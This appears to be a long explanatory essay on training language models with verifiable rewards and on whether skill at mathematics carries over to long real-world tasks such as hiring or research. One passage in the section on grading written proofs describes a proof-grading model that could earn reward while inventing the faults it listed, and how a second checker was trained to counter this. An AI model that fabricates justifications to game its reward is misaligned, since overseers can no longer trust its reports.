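It is also unclear how much of the behaviour was new. The starting model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues suggest that this training let the model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. Their experiment shows that a reward for correct answers can make a model check its work routinely, but not that the reward could create self-checking in a model that had never been trained on examples of it.

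### One verdict for a very long rollout

A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information, however long the rollout, and the basic version of GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a 30,000-token rollout reaches the right answer after spending 10,000 tokens on an approach the model later dropped, the algorithm reinforces those tokens as much as the decisive idea and the routine algebra. If a rollout is sound until an error in its last line, every token gets a negative advantage, including those in the correct steps.

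With enough rollouts, training separates useful steps from irrelevant ones. Useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures, so their probability rises on average, while the probability of irrelevant steps drifts up and down. But this averaging takes more compute as rollouts get longer, because a rollout ten times as long needs at least ten times as much compute to generate and is still graded only once.

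Developers can try to judge the steps separately. *DeepSeekMath* also tests a version in which a trained model scores each step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the scores for the steps that end after it. This gives more detailed feedback but requires training a model to tell good steps from bad ones. PPO's predictions of the final reward also provide feedback during a rollout. According to Guo and colleagues, these predictions become less reliable as reasoning gets longer, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote earlier. A wrong step may do no harm if the model later corrects it, and a mistaken approach can point to the right one.

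### Three ways to check mathematics

Everything described so far depends on the reward being correct. Developers have used three kinds of check for mathematics, which differ considerably in what they accept and in the resources they require.

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the final answer | Wrong answers | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer | Someone must know the answer beforehand |
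| Checking a proof in Lean | Any invalid step | A formal statement that differs from the intended problem | Stating the problem and writing every step in formal language |
| Grading a written proof with a trained model | Many errors and gaps in ordinary prose | Errors that the grader overlooks | Examples marked by experts, then many gradings per proof |

#### Matching the answer

A computer can match an answer against the correct one in almost no time, but this check also accepts invalid reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, so the answer passes just as it would after a proper calculation.

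Lucky guesses also earn rewards, but they were rarer on R1's mathematics questions than on its science questions. The roughly 26,000 mathematics questions had numbers, expressions or equations as answers, while the 22,000 science questions had four to eight options each. Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs because it was hard to tell whether they were correct.

That omission matters for research, where the goal is usually a proof. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs, and tend to approve obviously flawed proofs when asked to check them. An answer key also can't be used for open problems, because nobody knows the answers.

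#### Checking in Lean

AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, learns from proofs that Lean has checked. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes proving as a kind of game. At each step, the system receives the statements left to prove and chooses a **tactic**, a short command that carries out a step of the proof. Lean either rejects the tactic or applies it and shows what remains. The system loses one point for each tactic, which encourages short proofs. A search program tries many sequences of tactics, guided by a neural network that suggests which tactic to try next and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be.

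AlphaProof therefore gets feedback at every step, while R1-Zero got feedback only on whether its final answer was right. After each valid step, Lean shows exactly which goals are left. It doesn't show whether the step was useful, but the network can learn to evaluate the remaining goals.

The main difficulty was finding enough problems, since people had written relatively few in Lean. The team trained a language model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, and it turned about a million problems into around 80 million formal versions. Many of these presumably didn't match the originals, but a mistranslated problem is still a precise mathematical statement, so AlphaProof could practise by trying to prove or disprove it.

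AlphaProof's main training phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) for 20 days. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof needed days of computation, far more time than the contestants had.

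For a single hard problem, AlphaProof could also generate simpler, more general and otherwise related versions, then train on them before returning to the original. This raised its success rate on two sets of competition problems by about 15 percentage points compared with a 12-TPU-hour search, though the training took up to hundreds of TPU-days per problem. The method is limited by Lean's mathematical library, which didn't support olympiad-style geometry well enough for Hubert and colleagues to include it in their olympiad test set.

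#### Grading a written proof

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary prose. To train a model on such proofs, Shao and colleagues first had to build a grader. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. They then trained the grader to list the faults in a proof and predict the experts' score.

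This grader's reward depended only on the score, so it could correctly give a bad proof 0 while inventing the faults it listed. The team therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. After the grader trained with this extra feedback, the average quality of its reports, as rated by the second checker, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before.

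The next step was to train a model to write proofs and assess them itself. Leaving aside a condition on the format, its reward was

$$R = 0.76 \times (\text{proof score}) + 0.24 \times (\text{self-assessment score})$$

The model gets 0 for a worthless proof that it claims is perfect, up to 0.24 for a worthless proof whose faults it describes accurately, and 1 for a rigorous proof that it assesses accurately. Before this training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the separate grader easily found errors.

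On the hardest problems, the finished system began with 64 proofs and graded each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 gradings before any revision. It then revised the best proofs in response to the criticism until one passed all 64 gradings, or for at most 16 rounds. Human experts judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad. They gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

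These results show that a trained grader can be good enough to teach a model to write proofs, but that this takes much more work than matching an answer, even in mathematics. Competition proofs are short by research standards, and experts mostly agree on how to mark them. The same model produces all 64 gradings, so they aren't independent. Repeated grading helps when the model misses an error by chance, but not when it has a misconception that affects every reading.

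### The properties that make a task trainable

The AI researcher Jason Wei (not the Alexander Wei of OpenAI's olympiad team) offered a general explanation in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). He notes that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Others are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether the diet is healthy would take years. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check.

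Wei lists five things that make checking useful for training: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely reflects the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked instead of only passed or failed. Ranking is valuable in GRPO because the model learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem. In one of Wei's examples, the task is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller ones. Eight imperfect arrangements would all fail a test for the best possible answer, but a reward based on the size of the outer hexagon would still give them different scores.

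His evidence for the law is weaker than his reasoning. He points out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of these are easy to check. But he acknowledges that a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular, so there are few such benchmarks on which AI could have succeeded or failed.

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek used little reinforcement learning on software engineering when training R1 because evaluating each attempt took so long, and R1 improved much less over its predecessor there than in mathematics. They proposed running the evaluations in the background while training continued. Engineers can therefore reduce how much slow checks hold up training, at least when the delay comes from a computer program.

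Wei's list is mostly about how answers are checked. Mathematics also has advantages that concern the attempt itself, and these become obvious when one tries to apply the same training to an ordinary long task. Suppose a company wants to train an agent to run its hiring, which involves writing the advertisement, screening the applications, arranging interviews and recommending a candidate.

**Easy checks.** A computer can compare a numerical answer with the correct one in a fraction of a second. The verdict on a hiring decision is, in Wei's terms, slow, disputed and noisy. A company may need a year to find out whether it hired well, and the manager and the new colleagues may still disagree. The result also depends on things the agent didn't control, such as whether the new employee got proper training.

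**Mathematics offers an endless supply of problems of graded difficulty.** AlphaProof had 80 million statements to practise on, and a generator can produce harder ones on request. A company that fills 100 posts a year would need about 53,000 years to give a hiring agent as many attempts as R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts, at one attempt per post. The company also could not produce vacancies on request that the agent would get right about half the time.

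**Fast attempts.** A model can finish an attempt at a mathematics problem in minutes, and thousands of copies can work at once. A real-world task such as filling a job vacancy takes weeks or months, and faster chips would hardly shorten it, because applicants need time to respond and interviewers have other work.

**Restarts.** GRPO needs several attempts from the same starting point. A model can attempt the same math problem many times, but the company can't fill one vacancy eight times with the same applicants. It sees how the person it hired performs, but never how the rejected candidates would have done, so it has no group average to subtract. Old personnel records don't show this either. The company could compare the agent's decisions across different vacancies, but then it couldn't easily tell whether a good result came from a good decision or an easy vacancy.

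**The prompt contains all the information.** The mathematics questions in R1's training set averaged 122 tokens and included everything specific to the problem. A job description usually leaves out things like why the last person left or which requirements the manager would give up. An agent hiring for the job would have to ask, and the answers might change during the hiring process.

A model can delete a false start in a proof with no side effects. This matters because reinforcement learning works by trying things that often fail, and R1-Zero got more than four in five contest problems wrong at the start of training. A company could not responsibly let a hiring agent learn that way on real applicants, because a rejection letter sent to the best applicant may lose that person for good.

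Simulated applicants would solve several of these problems. The agent could repeat the same search thousands of times without harming anyone, but its reward would depend on how well the simulation predicted real people's work.

Parts of the job are already easy to check. A program can check whether two interviews clash or whether every applicant received a reply, so a developer could use RLVR to train an agent on those parts. An agent that did them perfectly might still recommend the wrong person.

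## The view that reasoning learned on mathematics carries over

Some of the best-known advocates of this view work at OpenAI. They think a model that can finish a hard proof has learned something about long tasks of every kind. Their statements often mix the claim that their training methods work outside mathematics with the claim that practice on mathematics improves other skills.

### What OpenAI's researchers say

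Alexander Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, the core team behind the olympiad model, avoided building a system just for mathematics, as they explain in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Brown had spent years on programs that played poker and the board game Diplomacy. With AI improving so fast, he no longer thought it worth spending that long on a system that could do only one task. The team therefore chose methods for long reasoning, parallel agents and hard-to-check work that OpenAI already used elsewhere or planned to use. They decided against Lean for the same reason. Wei thought informal reasoning applies to much more of the world than formal proof does.

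Written proofs appealed to the OpenAI team partly because they are hard to grade. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Hsu says earlier reasoning models did best on tasks that are easy to verify, such as problems with one correct number. Answers to the tasks people want help with may be mostly right with some errors, or right but badly written. In the announcement that appears in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Wei said that progress on proofs "calls for going beyond the RL [reinforcement learning] paradigm of clear-cut, verifiable rewards". The Decoder reports that as recently as June 2025, Terence Tao thought olympiad problems were too hard for AI, because training on long proofs seemed to need more human graders than anyone could hire. OpenAI hasn't explained how it overcame this problem.

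Wei concedes that readers agree about proofs more easily than about poems. Success with proofs therefore extends training slightly beyond work that can be checked instantly, to work that experts need time to judge but still agree on.

The olympiad was also weak evidence that the new methods had achieved much. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the model solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any that AI had solved. Because no problem fell between these two levels, the contest could hardly show how far the new methods had extended what AI could solve.

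The researchers often describe progress in terms of human time. On Wei's scale, an olympiad problem takes 100 minutes and a research result takes about 1,500 hours. Sébastien Bubeck uses a similar measure, "AGI time", in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with human-level ability in every area. Bubeck says that models could simulate a student's thinking for minutes two years earlier, and can now do so for days or even a week. This is his impression, not a measured time horizon.

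Human time may not be a good common scale for comparing mathematics with other tasks. After the olympiad, Wei thought the Millennium problems were "still very far away" because whole fields had spent lifetimes on them. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof fourteen months later. Yet press accounts in November 2026 put the newest models' horizon on METR's tasks at only about a working week. The comparison is loose, because most of those lifetimes went into approaches that failed and OpenAI used thousands of agents, but it suggests that a large jump in mathematics need not bring an equal jump elsewhere.

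OpenAI made its broadest claim when it announced the unit distance proof. It argued that if a model can keep a complicated argument coherent, connect distant areas of knowledge and produce work that survives expert scrutiny, those abilities are also useful in biology, physics, materials science, engineering and medicine. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further, saying there is "a definite transfer from mathematical reasoning to AI research", as quoted in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*.

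### The argument in three steps

Together, these remarks amount to the following argument:

1. To find a hard proof, a model must break the problem into parts, notice its own errors, drop approaches that fail and keep the goal in view.
2. A long project requires the same four operations.
3. A model that has learned these operations in a general form will use them in both.

Bubeck's reason for the claim about proofs is that a single mistake can destroy a long argument, so a model that writes long arguments has to find and fix its own mistakes. Suppose, for example, that a proof has 1,000 dependent steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. The chance that every step is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If the model catches and repairs 99 of every 100 errors, the chance of a correct proof rises to about 90%.

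The models' observed reasoning fits this view. The unit distance model tried and dropped many ideas before it found the right one. Brown could follow the olympiad model's confidence without understanding the mathematics, because it often wrote "good" when its confidence was high and added question marks when it was low.

But a person or another program can catch the errors instead of the model. Ernest Ryu, a former UCLA mathematics professor who now works at OpenAI, used ChatGPT to solve a 42-year-old problem about Nesterov's optimisation method. He had spent more than 40 hours on it alone without success, and solved it with ChatGPT in twelve hours over three evenings. According to The Decoder, Ryu caught the errors himself and steered the conversation towards promising directions. In other runs, Lean rejected false steps or staff assigned tasks to the agents. We therefore need the details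 of a run to tell whether the model performed the four operations itself, even when the problem was solved.

A team with six months to find out why a company's batteries fail early would use the same operations as a mathematician. It would divide the question into electrolyte, coating and assembly, and it would drop the coating theory if cells with a new coating failed just as fast. But it would notice errors differently. A mathematician can find a false line by rereading it or trying a small case, whereas the team would have to test a thermometer to learn that it reads two degrees too high, because rereading the laboratory notes wouldn't reveal it.

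OpenAI's researchers accept much of this. Wei expected the Physics Olympiad to be harder for AI than the Mathematical Olympiad because it has an experimental section. Pachocki says that a model meant to do medical research must learn about the real world, perhaps by running experiments. A project's goal can also change. The battery company might decide halfway through that it wants cheaper cells rather than longer-lasting ones. A model working on a fixed theorem gets no practice at noticing such a change.

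Pachocki has a better argument for the link, based on how long a model must work before its result can be judged. If a mathematics problem takes a year, everyone knows what would count as success, but what to do on the first day is, he says, "a very open-ended problem". The model must judge for itself whether a partial result is worth pursuing, and he believes this is the same difficulty it would face in a project that nobody can score.

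Hard mathematics and long real-world tasks are alike while the model is working, but not during training. Attempts at a mathematics problem are eventually judged right or wrong, and over many problems a model can learn from the results which kinds of partial result tend to lead to proofs. It can't learn this from work that never gets a clear verdict. Pachocki mentions that models may also get this judgement from learning to predict human text, which gives them an idea of what good unfinished work looks like. That may well help on unscored projects, but then the skill wouldn't come from practice on mathematics.

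The claim that models learn these operations in a general form is the least certain part of the argument. The day after OpenAI's olympiad announcement, Andy Jiang objected in the Lean community's chat that general training techniques can still produce a specialised model. For example, DeepMind used general techniques to train AlphaGo Zero, a program specialised in Go.

Sequoia's interviewer asked the olympiad team whether being great at competition mathematics makes a model great at everything else. Wei replied that the team had tried to improve reinforcement learning in general and was excited to apply the techniques in other domains. Brown said the next step was to build the result into OpenAI's other models, which would take time. Both talked about the method, and neither claimed in reply that the olympiad model was already better at other work.

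Pachocki claims "definite transfer" of the ability itself, but he supports this by saying that many of OpenAI's best researchers trained in mathematics or other theoretical fields. Bubeck similarly compares models to students, who learn mathematics because it forces them to think logically. Both arguments are analogies with people, and even among people it is hard to tell how much mathematics improves reasoning and how much it attracts those who already reason well.

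The skill also seems to spread unevenly within mathematics. Wei said that models did better on problems with many small steps than on hard combinatorics problems, which often require a leap of insight. The mathematician Daniel Litt thinks this unevenness could last, as the title of Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* indicates. If practice on algebra doesn't make a model equally good at combinatorics, we shouldn't expect it to do so for battery research.

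One recent result supports this view because it suggests that a model can have a general skill without showing it. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up, which removes its reasoning after every move, and 99.9% under one that let it keep that reasoning. Similarly, a model may lose track of a long project because its scaffold discards its notes, not because it lacks the ability to stay on course.

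### One model trained on everything

The main objection to the evidence for this view is that developers typically train a general-purpose model on mathematics, code and tool use during the same period. When the model then does well at all three, at least four explanations fit. Training on mathematics may have improved tool use, or the reverse. A stronger starting model may have improved both. Or the developer may have trained each skill to a high level separately, without either helping the other.

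Astra, for example, has produced mathematical results and also scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. It took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for its predecessor. Business Standard notes that such tasks require a model to keep working toward a goal across many decisions and corrections. On this view, mathematics should develop that sort of ability, but OpenAI also built Astra for computer work, so we can't tell from the score where the ability came from.

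In the case of the unit distance proof, practice on long tasks may have helped a model do mathematics, rather than the reverse. OpenAI stressed in May 2026 that the proof came from a general-purpose model that it hadn't trained specifically for mathematics. Two months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model that the company had trained for long-running tasks, and introduced it by recalling the May announcement. This appears to be the same model that found the proof.

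OpenAI's three results of late October 2026 also give this view little support. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zeka modelleri matematik, bilgisayar bilimi ve fizikte üç bilimsel sonuca* presents them as advances in mathematics, computer science and physics, but all three are mathematical arguments and none required an experiment.

The evidence is better for the claim that the training method carries over. Jerry Tworek of OpenAI said that the reinforcement learning system behind the olympiad model also helped train ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks with a computer. He said the same system helped train a model that came second in an AtCoder programming contest after writing code for nearly ten hours. The success of these models shows that one training system can produce several kinds of long work, but not that practice on one task improved another, because they were different models.

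Anyone who only wants to forecast AI can reply that this correlation is enough. If the same recipe produces both mathematical ability and capable agents, progress in mathematics is a sign of progress elsewhere, whether or not one skill causes the other. This holds as long as the two keep improving together.

The reply works best for tasks that models can practise and developers can grade. It works less well for a month-long project without a reliable check, because the training requires some way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Pachocki reports "very encouraging signs" that OpenAI can extend reinforcement learning to more general work, but gives no figures. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, he let AI spend a weekend on experiments that used to take him a week of coding, but didn't yet think it was ready to design complex systems.

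The two trends could also diverge because developers change what they train for. Pachocki says OpenAI used mathematics as its "North Star" for reasoning models because progress was easy to measure, but now focuses on how useful its models are in the real world. Agents could then improve quickly while mathematical scores hardly moved, and a forecaster who relied on those scores would miss the improvement.

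### What the view predicts

The claim about practice and the claim about method lead to different expectations, so experiments can tell them apart.

| Test | If practice on mathematics builds a general ability | If only the training method carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model on mathematics alone | It also gets better at planning and using tools, especially after practice on long problems | It improves little outside mathematics and similar questions |
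| Give models long sequences of simple steps | Better mathematical reasoners leave fewer errors uncorrected, without practice on such sequences | Reliability improves mainly after practice on long sequences |
| Give models long projects without a reliable check | Results improve along with mathematics, even if nobody trains on such projects | Results improve mainly where developers have found a way to grade the work |

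The training test needs a comparison group. A developer would start with two copies of one model, train one on mathematics and give the other an equal amount of training on something else. Without the second copy, the developer couldn't tell whether an improvement came from the mathematics or from extra training of any kind. If the copy trained on mathematics improved only on short written questions, even large gains would support the narrower claim.

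Evidence about the longest tasks will also take the longest to gather. As Brown told Sequoia Capital, testing a model that thinks for 1,500 hours takes 1,500 hours, or about two months for a single attempt.

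## The views that it does not carry over by itself

People who doubt that skill at mathematics will carry over to long real-world work disagree about what is missing. Some think developers lack easy ways to grade most kinds of work, and so can't train models on it. Others think models lack abilities that a proof rarely calls for, such as learning a particular job over several weeks. Better ways to grade work would solve the problem if nothing else is missing, but might not be enough if models also lack these abilities.

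### Ability grows where developers can check results

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, argues that the best predictor of whether AI will do a task well is whether it can practise it. In a November 2025 post that appears on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), he says that practice requires a model to be able to start again and make many attempts, with an automatic process rewarding each attempt. Mathematics meets all three conditions. For tasks that don't, Karpathy thinks developers must rely on weaker methods or on the "neural net magic of generalization fingers crossed", as he puts it in the copy on MarketNews. He doesn't deny that transfer happens, but thinks developers can't count on it.

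His best-known example from 2026 appears in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. OpenAI's free voice mode gets very simple questions wrong, while its most expensive coding agent can spend an hour restructuring a whole code base. The voice mode ran on an older model, which weakens the comparison, because the gap may be partly due to age and price. A fair test would give the same model both kinds of task. The nearest thing to such a test is a judgement by Mowshowitz, whose November 2026 review reports the Riemann proof and also calls AIs "remarkably bad" at writing, a task that can be short but that no program can reliably score.

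Karpathy's other example is chess, which improved sharply between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dubach reports in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that Karpathy attributes such jumps to what the laboratories happen to put into training. He told an audience in 2026 that "if you're in the circuits that were part of the RL, you fly", and that outside them you struggle. This qualifies his argument, because a program can check many tasks that no developer has trained models on, and models may be poor at those too. Dubach also reports that Karpathy expects AI to automate everything eventually, in an order that depends mainly on how verifiable the tasks are.

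Helen Toner separates two questions that Karpathy's argument combines. She asks in which fields besides mathematics and code developers can grade hard problems automatically, and how far gains on graded tasks will carry over to other work. If developers could grade nearly everything, they would hardly need gains to carry over, and if gains carried over very broadly, a few gradable fields would be enough. Toner thinks at least one of the questions must have a favorable answer for rapid progress to continue.

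Toner's own guess in 2025 was that a modest number of new checks, plus some spillover, would let small hand-made datasets, with hundreds or thousands of examples per field, cover the remaining tasks. That leaves a wide range of outcomes. A developer might be able to train a model to "be a personal assistant" with a single set of examples, or might need separate sets for booking a flight, scheduling a meeting and preparing a briefing. If each set needs 1,000 graded examples and a developer wants to cover 50 jobs with one set each, experts must grade 50,000 examples, which a large laboratory could afford. If every job splits into 200 skills that need their own sets, they must grade 10 million. Toner said she didn't know which end of the range was more likely.

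### Long work needs abilities that mathematics doesn't exercise

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) looked at how laboratories train their models and drew a different conclusion. Many companies now build **reinforcement learning environments**, which are graded practice settings where a model might learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argued that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, this spending is pointless, since people don't rehearse every program they might need before starting work. If models won't soon learn that way, he thought, AI that can do most human jobs isn't close.

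He meant **continual learning**, the ability to get better at a job by doing it. He illustrated it with a dinner conversation. A biologist said part of her work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for this would be easy.

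Patel didn't dispute this. He objected that the training would suit the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and that the biologist's next small task would need its own training. If her job contained 100 such tasks and an engineer needed three days for each, the whole job would take 300 working days, and another laboratory would have to repeat much of the work. A new colleague, by contrast, would need some slides and a few corrections.

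The biologist in this example can provide the check by labeling the dots, but the model has no efficient way to learn from her. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while people use it, so anything it learns during a job must fit into the text it can read at once or into notes that it consults later. Someone who has worked at a company for a month has learned which reports the manager reads and which instructions are out of date, whereas a mathematician working on a fixed theorem has much less of this kind of thing to learn.

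Daniel Litt (2025), one of the nine mathematicians who later examined the unit distance proof, made a similar list after the olympiad results of July 2025. He thought AI couldn't yet do high-quality mathematical research on its own for many of the same reasons it couldn't do many jobs. He named long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data as obstacles. The first three are abilities a model needs while it works. Unclear rewards are a checking problem, and the lack of data is largely one too, because a model whose work can be checked well can produce its own practice attempts.

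Karpathy also holds this second view, although people usually quote him for the first. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, summarised in ishankhire's *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026), he said that language models have no continual learning and no process of reflection, and that their responses vary too little. He thought fixing this would take new algorithms, and didn't expect bigger models or reinforcement learning on more kinds of task to be enough.

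### What a perfect grader would fix

Patel said in November 2026 that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. Both views can explain this, because no program can tell a good edit from a mediocre one and an editor has to learn over months what Patel likes.

Suppose a developer had a program that scored any edit exactly as Patel would. Patel's argument from December 2025 implies that this would help only a little, whereas if the missing check were the whole problem, reinforcement learning with the program should produce a good editor for him. The next client would need a different scoring program, and if Patel changed the format of his show, the model would keep making edits for the old format until somebody retrained it.

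The developer could narrow the gap between the views by training the model on thousands of simulated clients with different tastes. The model would make 20 edits for each client, get comments after every edit, and be rewarded only for the twentieth. It could score well only by learning what each client wanted, so learning on the job would become another skill that a check can train. Each useful verdict would require the computation for 20 edits, and simulating several months' work would require far more. The method would also depend on how closely the simulated clients resembled real ones. Still, the model may lack the ability to learn on the job because nobody has yet rewarded it in training.

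Notes might also help more than the second view implies. Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept its earlier reasoning, with no change to its parameters. But the benchmark's games are far shorter than a job, and everything the model needed to learn was on the screen.

### Why laboratories might buy environments anyway

Patel treated the purchases as a sign that the laboratories expected their models to generalise poorly. But the laboratories may be buying environments simply because it is often cheaper than waiting for transfer. If a product would earn $100 million a month, and a $10 million environment would make it ready three months sooner, the laboratory should buy the environment even if its researchers are certain that the skill will eventually appear without it.

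Patel anticipated a related reply, that it is more efficient to teach a skill once during training than to have every copy learn it again for every customer. He accepted this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but replied that most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company, and that there is no efficient way to teach those. This is a good reason to doubt that environments can cover whole jobs. But his concession about common tools weakens the purchases as evidence, since by his own account a laboratory would sensibly buy a browser environment either way.

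He also argued that a laboratory that expected to automate AI research soon wouldn't bother teaching its models to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides. But it might do so if consultants paid to use the models and that revenue helped fund the research.

His dilemma also leaves out partial transfer, which is roughly what Toner expected. Practice on mathematics and code might cut the number of examples a model needs to learn a new skill from a million to a thousand. Environments would then still be worth buying, even though models were generalising.

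Patel also cited low demand as evidence. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he thought companies would spend trillions on AI if it could replace them. He rejected slow adoption as an explanation because firms hire and train new people all the time. The low demand suggests that models lacked something important in late 2025, but it doesn't show what. Models would also have sold poorly if nobody could train them on ordinary office work because there was no grader for it.

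### How Litt lost his bet

Events have tested Litt's list of obstacles only in his own field, mathematics. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, whose company Mechanize makes reinforcement learning environments, that AI could not by itself produce a paper at the level of the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, by 2030. Litt put up $750 against $250, which made sense only if he thought he had at least a 75% chance of winning. By February 2026 he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He conceded in early August, days after OpenAI announced the ten Astra results.

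In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, he explained that he conceded because he expected such a paper very soon, although none existed yet. He had assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, and found this was "definitely not true". The strong results covered a fairly small part of what mathematicians do. He thought models still lacked many of the skills people use for such work, but could manage without those skills because they were far beyond people in other respects, such as breadth of knowledge.

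This explanation limits what we can infer from his defeat about other jobs. If models had become better at long-term planning and consistency in general, we should expect them to run projects better too. But if they succeeded through enormous knowledge and many quick attempts instead, they may still struggle with planning and consistency where that approach is impossible. For example, a hiring agent can't learn from books on recruitment why the last person left. Either way, we can't reliably predict which tasks AI will fail at from even a convincing list of abilities it lacks, because a task may have another solution that doesn't need those abilities.

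Litt had also said in July 2025 that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was obviously not "clearly on the horizon". Claude and Levent Alpöge claimed one sixteen months later. Terence Tao had suggested as late as October 2026 that a solution could not be expected before 2050, according to *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* in The New Indian Express. Tao said afterwards that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from the proof.

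Litt has since moved further in his essay *A beginning for mathematics* (13 September 2026), which takes as its premise that AI will soon be far better than people at most or all of mathematics. He says models are arguably still weaker at building theories, asking questions and explaining results. But he advises mathematicians not to reorganise their profession around these gaps, because the models are improving faster than universities can adapt.

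### Patel's change of mind

In December 2025 Patel found it "super implausible" that automated researchers lacking a child's ability to learn would solve continual learning. He expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years. On 13 November 2026 he reversed his conclusion in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

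In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeats his view that models lack basic learning abilities and says they are worse than people at almost everything. But he now thinks AI can achieve more without those abilities than he used to. He concluded from mathematics that models can solve very hard problems if the problems are well defined. He thinks AI research contains many such problems, so models could help invent the learning methods they lack.

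The philosopher Toby Ord objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium problem without doing either. He also thinks the weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so they value a new theory more than a long list of settled conjectures. An AI laboratory mainly wants training methods that work, whether or not anyone can explain them. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. One researcher told him that people could have invented it two years earlier by combining existing ideas. However, that is easier to see in hindsight, when everyone knows which ideas to combine.

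Patel's argument depends on whether a quick test can measure the missing abilities. Cindy Wu objected that most of the difficulty is in finding a measure that models can't game. Patel suggests several measures, including how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters a new video game, and whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that methods developed for one measure have often helped elsewhere. For example, the transformer was built for translation, and developers first tuned reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs.

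The video game test shows why Wu's objection is serious. ARC-AGI-3 is already a similar test, and Astra nearly reached the maximum score when it could keep its reasoning. Yet Patel says GPT-6 still can't edit his videos. The ARC-AGI-3 games may be too small, and a longer commercial game might be a better test. But if the missing ability is learning a job over three months, testing it properly takes about three months, and AI research loses much of the speed that makes it resemble mathematics.

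Others doubt that AI can yet do enough of the research. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises an argument by the technologist Ramez Naam, who reads OpenAI's data as showing that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. If he is right, AI has difficulty with long work even in the research that Patel expects to remove that difficulty.

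No comparable revision by Karpathy had turned up by late November 2026. In June, Karpathy wrote in a comment on Claude Fable 5, quoted by Willison, that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap". This fits his argument about checks, since programs are easy to test, but it isn't evidence of whether models had improved at anything else.

### Where the forecasts differ

Both views predict that models will be good at fixing a small bug and bad at running a year-long project with disputed goals, so we can decide between the views only by looking at other tasks.

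| Task | If only checks are missing | If abilities are missing too |
|---|---|---|
| Short and easy to check, such as fixing a bug | Good results | Good results |
| Short and hard to check, such as writing a one-page argument | Weak results until developers can grade it | Often good results, since little has to be learned during the work |
| Long and easy to check, such as rebuilding a company's software against complete tests | Good results after enough practice | Results worsen as the work comes to depend on things learned along the way |
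| Long and hard to check, such as choosing a new research direction | Weak results until developers can grade it | Weak results even after developers can grade it |

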